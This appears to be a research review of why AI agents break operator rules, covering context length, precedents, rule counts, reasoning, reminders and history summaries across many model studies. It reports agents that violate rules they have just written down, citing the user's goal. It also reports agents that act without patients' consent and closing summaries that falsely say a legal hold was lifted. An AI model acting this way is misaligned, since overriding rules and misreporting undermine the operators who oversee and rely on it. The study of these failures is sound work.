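| Model | Fixed output, without and with reasoning | Varied task, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17%, 64% | 57%, 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2%, 68% | 4%, 60% |

These figures come from the paper's table on reasoning, which lists GPT-5.2's fixed-output rate without reasoning as 17%. The table of results for all 13 models lists it as 10%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the gain is large with either figure.

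Reasoning doesn't always get the model to follow the instruction, though. In one run with eight earlier replies that contradicted the instruction, Hermes-4 noted that its answers of "EU" were a mistake, wrote that every answer from now on should be "USA", and then answered "EU". In another, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but the conversation already contained 43 French translations. Hermes-4 reasoned that the user had probably meant French and kept translating into French.

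That second answer could be reasonable. The user in the script never objects to a wrong reply in 43 turns, which is some evidence about what the user wants. To test this reading, Camassa and Shiller told six models that the earlier replies were scripted and that the instruction still applied. Five complied more often, and Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%. But Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, and the average gain of eight points is well within the margin of error. Misunderstanding may explain some of the failures, but most of these models still broke the rule often after the explanation.

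Asking a model to predict its next reply before giving it raised compliance on fixed outputs from 10% to 33% in GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 41% to 14% in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A hundred tool calls and a request for a summary

In JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction*, the engineer Denis Domanskii describes a similar failure in a working agent, which had made about 100 tool calls while fixing a bug in an open-source project. Its context was nearly full, so the harness prompted the model to summarise its findings. The model returned another tool call instead. The harness stored that call as the summary, and the agent started the whole task again.

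Domanskii tried sending an empty list of tools, but the model called one anyway. Moving the request for a summary into the system prompt didn't help either. Once, the model wrote a summary, but inside a call to save it to a file. The model complied when Domanskii pasted the entire history into a single message, with tags around each call and result, and asked for a summary of that text. The calls then no longer appeared as the model's own turns. This is one engineer's account, without failure rates or the model's name. But moving the request had failed on its own, so the new layout of the history is probably why this worked.

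The same layout may be a poor choice for an agent's ordinary steps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compares it with the usual separate messages on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. All three did about 6–8% better with separate messages on a benchmark of multi-turn tool calls.

### A correct decision that leads to a violation

In the cases so far, the earlier replies were wrong under the current rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct replies can also lead to violations. An agent works through a queue of ten requests, such as deleting old files, and for each one it can act, skip the item or ask the user. The seventh file is under a legal hold, so deleting it is a violation. In one version of the queue, the third file carries the same kind of marking, but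 the legal department has lifted the hold and the agent may delete it. In the other version, the third file is an ordinary one. The queues are otherwise identical, so any difference in how the agent handles the seventh file comes from the third.

The share of runs without a violation fell in all 13 open-weight models tested. It fell from 94.5% to 47.1% in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and from 99.5% to 76.6% in Qwen3.5-9B, but only from 100% to 98.9% in Qwen3.8-27B. These drops are on the high side because they come from the decoding setting with the largest effect in each model. The models have 2.5 to 36 billion parameters, and most came out in 2026.

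To find the cause, Tian and colleagues changed the agent's deletion of the third file to a skip in the record, which made the agent more likely to skip the seventh file too. The same edit to an ordinary file had only about a fifth of the effect. Similarity also mattered for refunds. Nemotron-3.5 wrongly approved a $2,400 refund in 10% of runs after correctly approving one of $210, and in 58% after correctly approving one of $2,150. One precedent was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little, whereas in Camassa and Shiller's experiment compliance kept falling as contrary replies accumulated.

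Some agents wrote in their closing summaries that the legal department had released the seventh file, when it had released only the third. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, so the agents seem to have failed to check the current item.

The prompt in these queues didn't state the rule, so the agent had to infer it from each item's record, which makes the result weaker evidence about explicit instructions. But Tian and colleagues also ran four of the models, with reasoning on, in a simulated telephone company with a written rule against lifting the suspension on a line whose contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke the rule in 5% of runs after an unrelated change and in 62% after correctly lifting another suspension. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 0.3% and 2.5%.

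### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes also carry over from one reply to the next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns to make a chosen share of the totals wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old error couldn't by itself make a new answer wrong.

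Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier errors rose. With no errors in the history, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone wasn't the problem. Their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the text. The harness also deletes earlier reasoning, which may help by making the model think about each turn afresh.

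*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the conversation already contained a wrong answer, with no feedback that it was wrong, performance dropped by 38% on spatial-reasoning problems and 40% on coding. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by a further 14% or more. Even a correct earlier solution made models more likely to reuse its approach. Reinforcement learning on conversations with planted errors improved results in such conversations by 43–60% over the same training without them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that invented facts and quirks of style in a model's replies to real users also reappeared in later turns.

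A harness may do better to point out an agent's past error in a note than to rewrite the record as if the error never happened. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value. They then edited the record and had a newer model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, take over. The new model got 66% of the next targets right when a note pointed out the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note had no content. The share fell from 50% to 44% when they rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value all along.

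Rewriting the record did not help, as it should have if models simply copied what they saw. The new record put the right value into the agent's own call, but the wrong value was still in the environment, and the agent had no reason to fix it. A recorded error is therefore useful evidence as well as a bad example. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), which draws on building the agent Manus, similarly advises leaving failed actions in the context so that the model can learn from them. It reports no measurements, and Gumaan's small models mostly did the opposite of learning from failed actions.

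### Do structured replies strengthen the pull?

Tool calls and other structured replies look alike because they use the same braces and field names in the same order. If models imitate uniform replies more strongly than varied ones, an agent that writes only JSON may copy its earlier replies more than one that writes prose. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. A test would give one agent the same history in uniform and in varied formats and compare how often it breaks a rule with each.

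Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that, at each point in a new reply, the model attended disproportionately to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies. Replies with a fixed layout would line up especially well by position. But attention patterns don't prove that earlier replies cause the model to break instructions, and the study measured task scores, not how often the model did so. Ji recommends varying the format and wording of past steps. Manus does this because its agent tends to repeat similar actions on repetitive work, such as reviewing 20 résumés, but again Ji gives no figures.

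However, both Llama models resisted better with fixed outputs. A JSON call is also a mixed case because its layout is fixed while its values change, and Camassa and Shiller didn't test replies like that. Tian and colleagues saw their effect both with calls written as JSON text and with the models' built-in tool-call format, but both formats are uniform.

If the inference is right, the office agent's past replies would make it more likely to keep to JSON, because every valid JSON object in the context is another example of the required format. They would also make it more likely to send the same call again, which its other rule forbids.

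## How violations rise as the context fills

The office agent's run had only four steps. As a longer run fills the context, several things change at once. The context holds more tool descriptions, file contents and other text, along with more of the agent's own replies from earlier turns. The operator may have added more rules, and the task may have become harder. Any of these could make the agent break a rule, and only experiments that vary them separately can show which one does.

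### A debugging session with eight rules

Gamage varied the number of turns and the amount of text in 4,416 scripted conversations with 12 models. In each, the model helps debug a web application. At turn 2 it reads a policy file containing the three requirements and five prohibitions. The user then asks for a few specific checks, and from turn 6 just tells the model to carry on. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks it against all eight rules. Nearly every combination of model, length and version has 30 conversations, all at temperature zero.

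Gamage recorded results rule by rule for four of the 12 models. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed each rule when it had only the three tools it needed.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
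| End with a set marker | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |

Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the required incident number appeared in every report. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay as the context grows and requirements persist, but the table supports a narrower claim. Two of the five prohibitions account for most of the violations, and both forbid a layout that models tend to use in technical reports. Compliance with the bans on the first person and on "however" hardly changed. Gamage also didn't control the length of the reports, and a longer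 report has more chances to contain a bullet point.

The other three models differed a lot. Qwen3.5-397B followed the bullet-point rule 60% of the time at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25. It always included the incident number but wrote the closing marker in fewer than half of its reports at every length. Nemotron 3 Super showed no steady trend on bullet points. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of its 363 conversations. Gamage doesn't know why, but Gemma's result shows that the decline isn't inevitable at these lengths and isn't caused by the scoring program.

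For the remaining eight models, Gamage reports only the share of conversations in which the final report broke at least one rule. Of all 12 models, seven had a higher share at turn 25 than at turn 5, three had a lower share and two had the same share. The share rose from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku. The rise from 16% to 27% in Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

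### More tokens or more turns?

A second version of the conversation added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools that the task didn't require. At turn 5, this raised the average context from 2,639 tokens to 12,623, and eight of the 12 models broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations. That share rose from 27% to 63% for Mistral Large 3 and from 3% to 23% for Llama 3.3 70B. By turn 25, the shares for the two versions differed by no more than ten percentage points in ten of the models.

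That pattern suggests that the amount of text matters more than the number of exchanges. Gamage's regression supports this, since the number of tokens in the context predicted failure and the number of turns had no measurable effect.

A third version replaced the cloud tools with 20 descriptions of monitoring probes that had the same structure and slightly more tokens. These had no effect in Llama 3.3 70B, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash they had 38% of the effect of the cloud tools. Gamage therefore attributes between 62% and 100% of the effect to the content of the tool descriptions rather than their length.

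The explanations drawn from the regression and the padding test can't both be complete. In most of the data, the conversations with the most tokens are also the ones with the cloud tools, so the token count partly reflects the presence of those tools. The padding test is better designed, but its evidence is limited. It divides up effects of only 12.7 and 7.3 percentage points, with about 180 conversations per version, and it doesn't cover Mistral or Qwen. The only safe conclusion is that irrelevant but plausible tool descriptions raised violations early in a conversation in most of these models.

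The models could probably still find the rules. Gamage's conversations peaked at roughly 35,000 tokens, and in Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five other models answered questions about facts in an invented reference book almost perfectly with up to about 64,000 tokens of it in the context. But each of those questions identified what to look for. A model writing an incident report has to apply the ban on bullet points without being asked about it.

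In Gamage's data, compliance with that ban drops below half at around turn 11 in Mistral Large 3 (95% interval, turns 5 to 17) and around turn 7 in Qwen3.5-397B. Gamage advises restating the rules before that point and writes that this restores compliance, but reports no measurement of it.

### Why the requirements lasted

Gamage favors the explanation that the accumulated text competes with the policy file for the model's attention. On this account, compliance with a prohibition falls because the model has to suppress a habit in every reply. Compliance with a requirement falls less because each reply that includes the incident number is an example for the next.

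The second half of this is the effect that Camassa and Shiller measured, except that here the examples support the rule. The same effect also weakens prohibitions, since a bullet point at turn 10 is still in the context at turn 16. Gamage concludes that such examples can't explain the whole result, because compliance with requirements should then have been near 100% from turn 5, and in Nemotron it wasn't.

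This argument seems weak, because examples take time to build up. Without the extra tools, Nemotron included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25. Its use of "STATUS:" rose from 57% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 10. An increasing number of compliant replies in the context would produce this kind of rise, whereas competition for attention would produce a fall. Giving a model a long conversation in which every earlier reply obeys every rule could settle the matter, but Gamage leaves that experiment to future work.

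### A harder task in the same prompt

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested models without any earlier replies in the context. It took 90 single prompts from IFEval, a set of writing tasks with format rules that a program can check, and added further work to each, such as a trivia question, some school maths problems or a news article to summarise. Even the longest version averaged under 900 tokens, so a full context can't explain the results. The table shows how often each model followed the format rule.

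| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Trivia question | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| One maths problem | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| Three maths problems | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| Five maths problems | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| News article to summarise | 78% | 79% | 87% |

Every addition lowered compliance, and five maths problems lowered it by 17 to 20 points. The decline wasn't steady, since DeepSeek and Llama both did better with three problems than with one, and several of the smaller differences could be chance. Adding problems also made the replies longer, not just the task harder. With five problems, the average reply grew from 538 tokens to 1,150, so the model had to follow the rule across about twice as much text.

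Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a reply or its overall structure. Adding one maths problem cut both DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase and Llama's compliance with a rule to answer in JSON by 50 points. Compliance with bans on commas and particular words barely fell. Mittal used only six prompts for each type of rule, so these figures are rough.

In Mittal's study the prohibitions held and the requirements failed, which appears to be the reverse of Gamage's result. The two studies agree more closely on similar rules. Gamage's ban on a single word also held, at 90% or more in all four models. Gamage's least reliable requirement in Qwen was the marker at the end of each reply, the kind of rule that did worst in Mittal's study. The studies also differ in that Mittal's models had no earlier replies to copy a required phrase from.

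Whether a rule requires or forbids something may therefore matter less than how strongly the model tends towards the forbidden output and whether it has to do something after a long stretch of other writing. Rana also found that the first of these predicts violations. The office agent's rule to reply only in JSON looks vulnerable on both counts if the model tends to add a friendly sentence before or after the object.

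The format rule also interfered with the maths. Adding it to the prompt lowered the three models' accuracy on single maths problems by 3 to 11 percentage points.

### From five rules to five thousand

Mittal also gave the models several format rules at once. With one rule and no added work, o4-mini always complied. With five rules, it followed all of them in 55% of prompts, and adding three maths problems lowered that to 33%. Llama 3.3 70B followed all five in 95% of prompts without the maths problems and 75% with them.

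Eliav extended this in July 2026 to newer models and between 10 and 160 rules. The task was to write a short essay. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules each named a word to include or avoid. The table shows the share of essays that satisfied every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
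|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model produced a single perfect essay.

Some of this decline is plain arithmetic. If a model keeps each rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps all $N$ of them is

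$$P(\text{all kept}) = p^N$$

With ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a perfect essay 94% of the time, which corresponds to keeping each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it should write a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules. It did so only 24% of the time, which corresponds to keeping each rule about 96.5% of the time. So the model broke each rule more often when it had more rules to follow. The true effect is probably larger, because the five permanent rules are harder than the others and make up half of the ten-rule list but only an eighth of the 40-rule list.

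Eliav finds the same collapse by 80 rules when counting only those five. This may be partly because the rules interfere with each other, since it is harder to stay within a word limit while fitting in dozens of required words.

The format and placement of the rules made little consistent difference. Four of the five models did about equally well with rules in Markdown, plain text, prose or tables. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept 18 percentage points fewer of its 40 rules when they were written as prose than as plain text, often because it replied with leftover notes from checking the rules instead of an essay. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share kept by 7 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 9 in Gemini and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5.

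Eliav's study builds on *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), in which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The top reasoning models included nearly all the words on lists of up to at least 150, then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start, and GPT-4o declined early and fast. Models were most likely to favour words early in the list over those at the end when the list had around 150 to 200 words. With more than 300, they missed words throughout the list.

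Newer models do far better on this test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells software for monitoring agents, reports a rerun from May 2026. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words with lists of up to 5,000, except for a dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half at 2,000. Some failures were new. With very long lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and replied that the report was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning.

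The results from Arize and Eliav seem to conflict because they measure different things. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses 50, so Eliav would count it as a failure. Including a word is also about the easiest rule to follow, because one mention anywhere satisfies it permanently, whereas a prohibition applies to every token. Operators who can tolerate a few misses can now write very long instructions, but those who need every rule kept every time should be cautious well before 80 rules, at least with the models Eliav tested.

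### Limits on tool use

An agent with tools faces several of these loads at once. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tool-use tasks, with an average of seven types of limit each and prompts of about 4,750 tokens. Some limits cap the number of tool calls or rounds, and others fix the order of calls or the form of the final answer. A program checks every step. If the model breaks a limit, the program returns an explanation of the violation and lets the model try again.

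The nine models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each broke at least one limit in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on finished the most tasks without any violation, at 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 broke more limits but recovered better, correcting 65% of its violations after feedback, compared with 19% for OpenAI's o3. It finished 34% of the tasks if corrected violations are not counted against it.

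Models did worst on the form of the final answer and on resources, meaning calls and rounds. The resource limit they broke most often was the total number of calls. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards models for reaching an answer by trial and error, however many calls that takes. Like the office agent's rule against repeating a failed call, the limit on total calls depends on what the agent has already done. The study doesn't vary the number of limits and the length of the prompt separately, so it can't show how much each contributes.

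Models from the second half of 2026 still break format rules in single prompts. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 15 models on IFBench, the instruction-following test that Camassa and Shiller also used. The share of prompts in which a model kept every rule ranged from 63% for Claude Opus 5 to 83% for MiniMax M3 and the August 2026 version of Qwen3.8-Max, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 73%. The scores come from different sources with different settings, so small gaps mean little.

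These scores are also poor predictors of how a model behaves as an agent. Guo and colleagues ran the same 15 models as customer-service agents for a simulated bank and rated whether each action was appropriate, authorised and consistent with the bank's rules. The lowest rating, 34 out of 100, went to MiniMax M3, the best model on IFBench, and the highest, 60, went to Claude Opus 5, the worst on IFBench.

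In a follow-up, they restored unfinished bank conversations and had three models continue from the same points several times. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's policy repeatedly, GLM-5.2 less often, and Claude Fable 5 occasionally. But none of these tests varies the length of the conversation, and nobody appears to have repeated Gamage's experiment on these newer models.

### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

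Reasoning also adds text to the context, and two studies found different effects on how well models follow rules. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 open-weight reasoning models 420 maths problems with one to three format rules, such as answering without commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules in 51% of its answers. In the three models for which they grouped answers by reasoning length, compliance fell as the reasoning got longer.

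Problem difficulty could explain that result, because harder problems call for more reasoning and models also break more rules on them. So Fu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning artificially. Each time a small model with 1.5 billion parameters was about to finish thinking, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model followed a smaller share of the rules as they did this more often. They also trained the same model further with different caps on the length of its replies. It followed all the rules in 19% of answers with a cap of about 1,000 tokens, and in 14% with a cap of 8,000. They attribute the decline to the distance that long reasoning puts between the rule and the answer.

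Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found a large effect in the other direction. Their agent has to archive unlocked log files and must never touch a locked one. The rule never changes, but a background job switches some of the locks during the run and announces only which file it changed. The violation rate is the share of move and delete attempts that target a locked file.

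| Files and condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| All files, no reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| All files, reasoning before each command | 1.4–2.3% | 3.4–4.8% |
| Files whose lock never changed, no reasoning | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Files whose lock never changed, with reasoning | at most 0.4% | at most 1.7% |

(The ranges cover different amounts of earlier text kept in the context.)

Without reasoning, neither model broke the rule before the first lock changed, but both broke it more often as the run went on. In runs twice as long, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning. With reasoning, and with the harness keeping only past commands and results, the rate was 4.6%, so reasoning didn't fully offset the effect of a longer run.

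Differences in what the models reason about probably explain most of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues' models reason about mathematics and then have to follow an unrelated rule about commas. Mouseli and Moayedi's agent reasons about which files it may move, which is the decision its rule governs.

The control experiments support this. On 400 saved decisions, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut the violation rate from 49% to 6%, whereas the same number of dots made no real difference. An accurate table of the locks only cut it to 32%, so the model also had to work out how the locks affected its next command.

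The studies also differ in that Fu and colleagues compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning, while Mouseli and Moayedi compared reasoning with none. Both results could hold for the same model if some reasoning about the rule helps but a lot of further reasoning about something else hurts. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, which kept all the format rules in only 38% of its maths answers but, with reasoning, almost never touched a locked file.

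Ye and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 better at staying within limits on particular tools, but it broke the limit on total calls much more often. They suggest that reasoning led the model to plan its use of the scarce tools more carefully, but also to try more things.

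## What happens when the context is cut down or the rule is restated

If a long context makes violations more likely, an operator can shorten it or repeat the rule close to where the model has to apply it. Harnesses also shorten contexts because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. But violations may fall or rise depending on what is removed. The table shows five ways of changing a context, each applied to the office agent.

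| Change | Example | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing irrelevant material | Leave out the description of `wait` | Anything the filter wrongly discards |
| Restating the rule | Repeat "reply only with a JSON object" before each step | Nothing, though the context gets longer |
| Giving coarser results | Return "error" instead of "file not found" | Details that might suggest a better action |
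| Summarising the history | Replace steps 1 to 3 with a short paragraph | Exact wording, and any step the summary omits |
| Deleting a failed attempt | Remove step 1 and its error message | The text of the call and the fact that it failed |

### Showing the agent only what it needs

Most of a web page's code is irrelevant to any one task, so web pages are an obvious thing to filter. In *Improving LLM-based Autonomous Web Agents with Filtering*, Guo, Koh and Li (2026) trained a small model to rank page elements by relevance, then passed only the top half to an agent working on WebArena. Filtering raised Llama-2-70B's success rate from 1.97% to 2.96%, or about eight more of the benchmark's 812 tasks. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 6.65% to 5.84%, probably because it could already read most of the full page and filtering sometimes removed an element it needed. The paper measures only task success.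 It came out in September 2026, but the research dates from 2023.

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to rules. Its customer-service agents follow written procedures, such as checking a customer's identity, credit and risk before deciding on a loan. One design puts the whole procedure and every tool in the system prompt. The other shows the model only the instructions and tools for the current step, and the harness uses the result of each call to choose the next step. A conversation scores zero if any call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score is the share of arguments the agent got right.

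| Model | Whole procedure | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

For the two GPT models, the whole improvement came from conversations in which something went wrong. When everything worked, GPT-4o scored 0.87 whether it saw the whole procedure or only the current step. When a tool failed, it scored 0.51 with the whole procedure and 0.86 with only the current step. Agents that could see the whole procedure often carried on to later steps after a failure.

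Agents that saw one step at a time couldn't do that, because they didn't have the later tools and the harness controlled when they moved on. The harness also tracked the agent's progress, so the model didn't have to. The test therefore measures the combined effect of less text, fewer tools and a program that enforces the order of steps. Testing an agent with narrowed rules but all of its tools would show how much the text alone contributes. All four models date from 2024.

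### Restating the rule

An operator can also leave the full rules in place and repeat the relevant ones next to each request. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, using GPT-4o on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A second model picked out the rules that applied to each request. The average success rate rose only slightly, from 51.4% to 52.75%, with a gain on airline tasks and a small loss on shop tasks. Consistency improved more, with a 12.7% rise in the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts. But the setup also added a list of the customer's earlier requests and a shortlist of tools, so the restated rules may account for only part of the improvement.

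Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders on three open-weight models that played the customer in τ-bench. They restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for the next token, $q_t$, with those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens $y$ and is zero when the two models agree exactly. Reminders lowered the average divergence by 6–12%, and the average rating from a judge model, o1, rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

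This is indirect evidence, because a model can differ from GPT-4.1 without breaking a rule. The same study includes a task closer to the office agent's, where the model had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and a word limit while the user pushed for a chattier style. With reminders, the divergence settled at a lower level in Llama 3.1 8B (17.6, down from 20.4) but at a slightly higher level in Llama 3.1 70B (15.7, up from 14.8). Dongre and colleagues don't report how often the models broke the rules.

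The position of a rule seems to matter less than its wording. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to read a set of files one at a time, but also gave them a tool that could read all the files in one call. The instruction's wording explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance, and its position explained 8.9%. Tool descriptions were a poor place for it, with 26% compliance compared with 55%. When told "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 read every file individually, while GPT-4o read none individually.

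Shin also reports that a single correction during the session fixed the behaviour in all 30 cases. But the default prompt in these sessions was "check these files", with no instruction to avoid the batch tool, so the correction may have been the first clear statement of the rule rather than a reminder.

Reminders can help if a model has overlooked a rule, but models also break rules they have just considered. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents read a rule in the documentation and then ran into obstacles while pursuing a user's goal. In 87 of the 98 violations that the researchers had judged in detail, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents usually cited the user's goal as justification. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, the agents read the guide on getting consent in 76% of runs but still often acted without consent.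 Among runs that achieved all the required outcomes, the median first breach of this kind came 42% of the way through, so a nearly full context is unlikely to be the main cause.

Reminders didn't reduce repetition either. When Chen and colleagues had the harness remind Qwen3-8B whenever a detector found it stuck, the agent looped in 58.7% of runs, compared with 57.3% without the reminder. Gamage advises restating rules before they start to fail but gives no measurement, and these studies offer only modest support for that advice.

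### False results on a mechanical puzzle

In one study, an agent performed better when it had less accurate information about the results of its moves. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, used a wooden board with four moving parts, some of which block others. The agent has 20 moves to free one particular part. They first had OpenAI's o1 direct a robot arm, with ten attempts using colour images and ten using an exact list of positions. It succeeded eight times with each. It misread the outcome of about 22% of its moves with images, compared with 5% with the list, but all eight successes came within 11 moves with images and within 15 with the list.

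Ten attempts are too few to establish a difference, so Zenkri and Brock tested the effect of errors directly. They simulated the board with GPT-4o and had the program, with a set probability, report the opposite of what had happened. With accurate reports, the model solved 23.3% of the puzzles. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved about 2.85 times as many, or roughly two-thirds. The model repeated a sequence of at least three moves in about 80% of attempts with accurate reports, and that share was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false. Raising the share of false reports above 40% made both measures worse.

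The probable explanation is that a failed move leaves the board unchanged, so the model is given the same position again and makes the same choice, while a false report changes the model's input. False reports are a poor method for a real agent, which needs accurate reports of whether, for example, a payment went through. The program also added errors instead of leaving out detail, so this doesn't test coarser results in the ordinary sense. Gumaan's shortened error messages are a better example of coarser results, and they had no measurable effect on repetition in two small models. Zenkri and Brock point out that neither of the models they used is still state of the art.

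### Summarising the history

A long-running agent's history eventually exceeds the model's context window, so many harnesses replace the older steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects loops on CodeGym, a set of coding problems converted into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In their main setting, whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the system prompt, the task and the six most recent messages, and had the same model summarise everything in between. It instructed the model to keep exact values, results and the actions already taken.

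With its full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. With summaries, it looped in 51.0% of runs at a limit of 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. Task success fell from 31.7% with the full history to 25.1% at 4,096 tokens and 20.0% at 2,048. Cutting off the older history without summarising it gave a loop rate of 65.3% and the lowest task success, at 18.0%.

Most of the other models looped more with summaries too.

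| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini agents had shorter runs, so the harness summarised their history at 1,400 tokens. Their rows cover only the tasks long enough to trigger a summary, between 139 and 226 of the 300. Because long runs loop more in any case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate appears to rise 2.9 times when the tasks aren't matched, but rises 1.9 times when they are. Llama-3.1-8B is a clear exception, perhaps because it already looped so often with its full history. The comparison includes no Claude or GPT models.

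Chen and colleagues tried summaries with a trace of every call, with warnings about past actions and with a ledger of what the agent had tried. Qwen3-8B looped in 52.0%, 54.0% and 62.7% of runs respectively, so none of these did much better than the ordinary summary, and the ledger may have done worse. Of the five methods tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped most often with an action trace, in 64.4% of runs. A memory from which the agent could retrieve older steps worked better for Qwen3-8B, which looped in 42.7% of runs, but that was still well above its rate with the full history.

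The extra loops came from repeats of calls that the harness had summarised. With summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that was still verbatim in its context in 25.2% of runs, close to the full-history rate. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that were no longer in the context verbatim and appeared, if at all, only in the summary.

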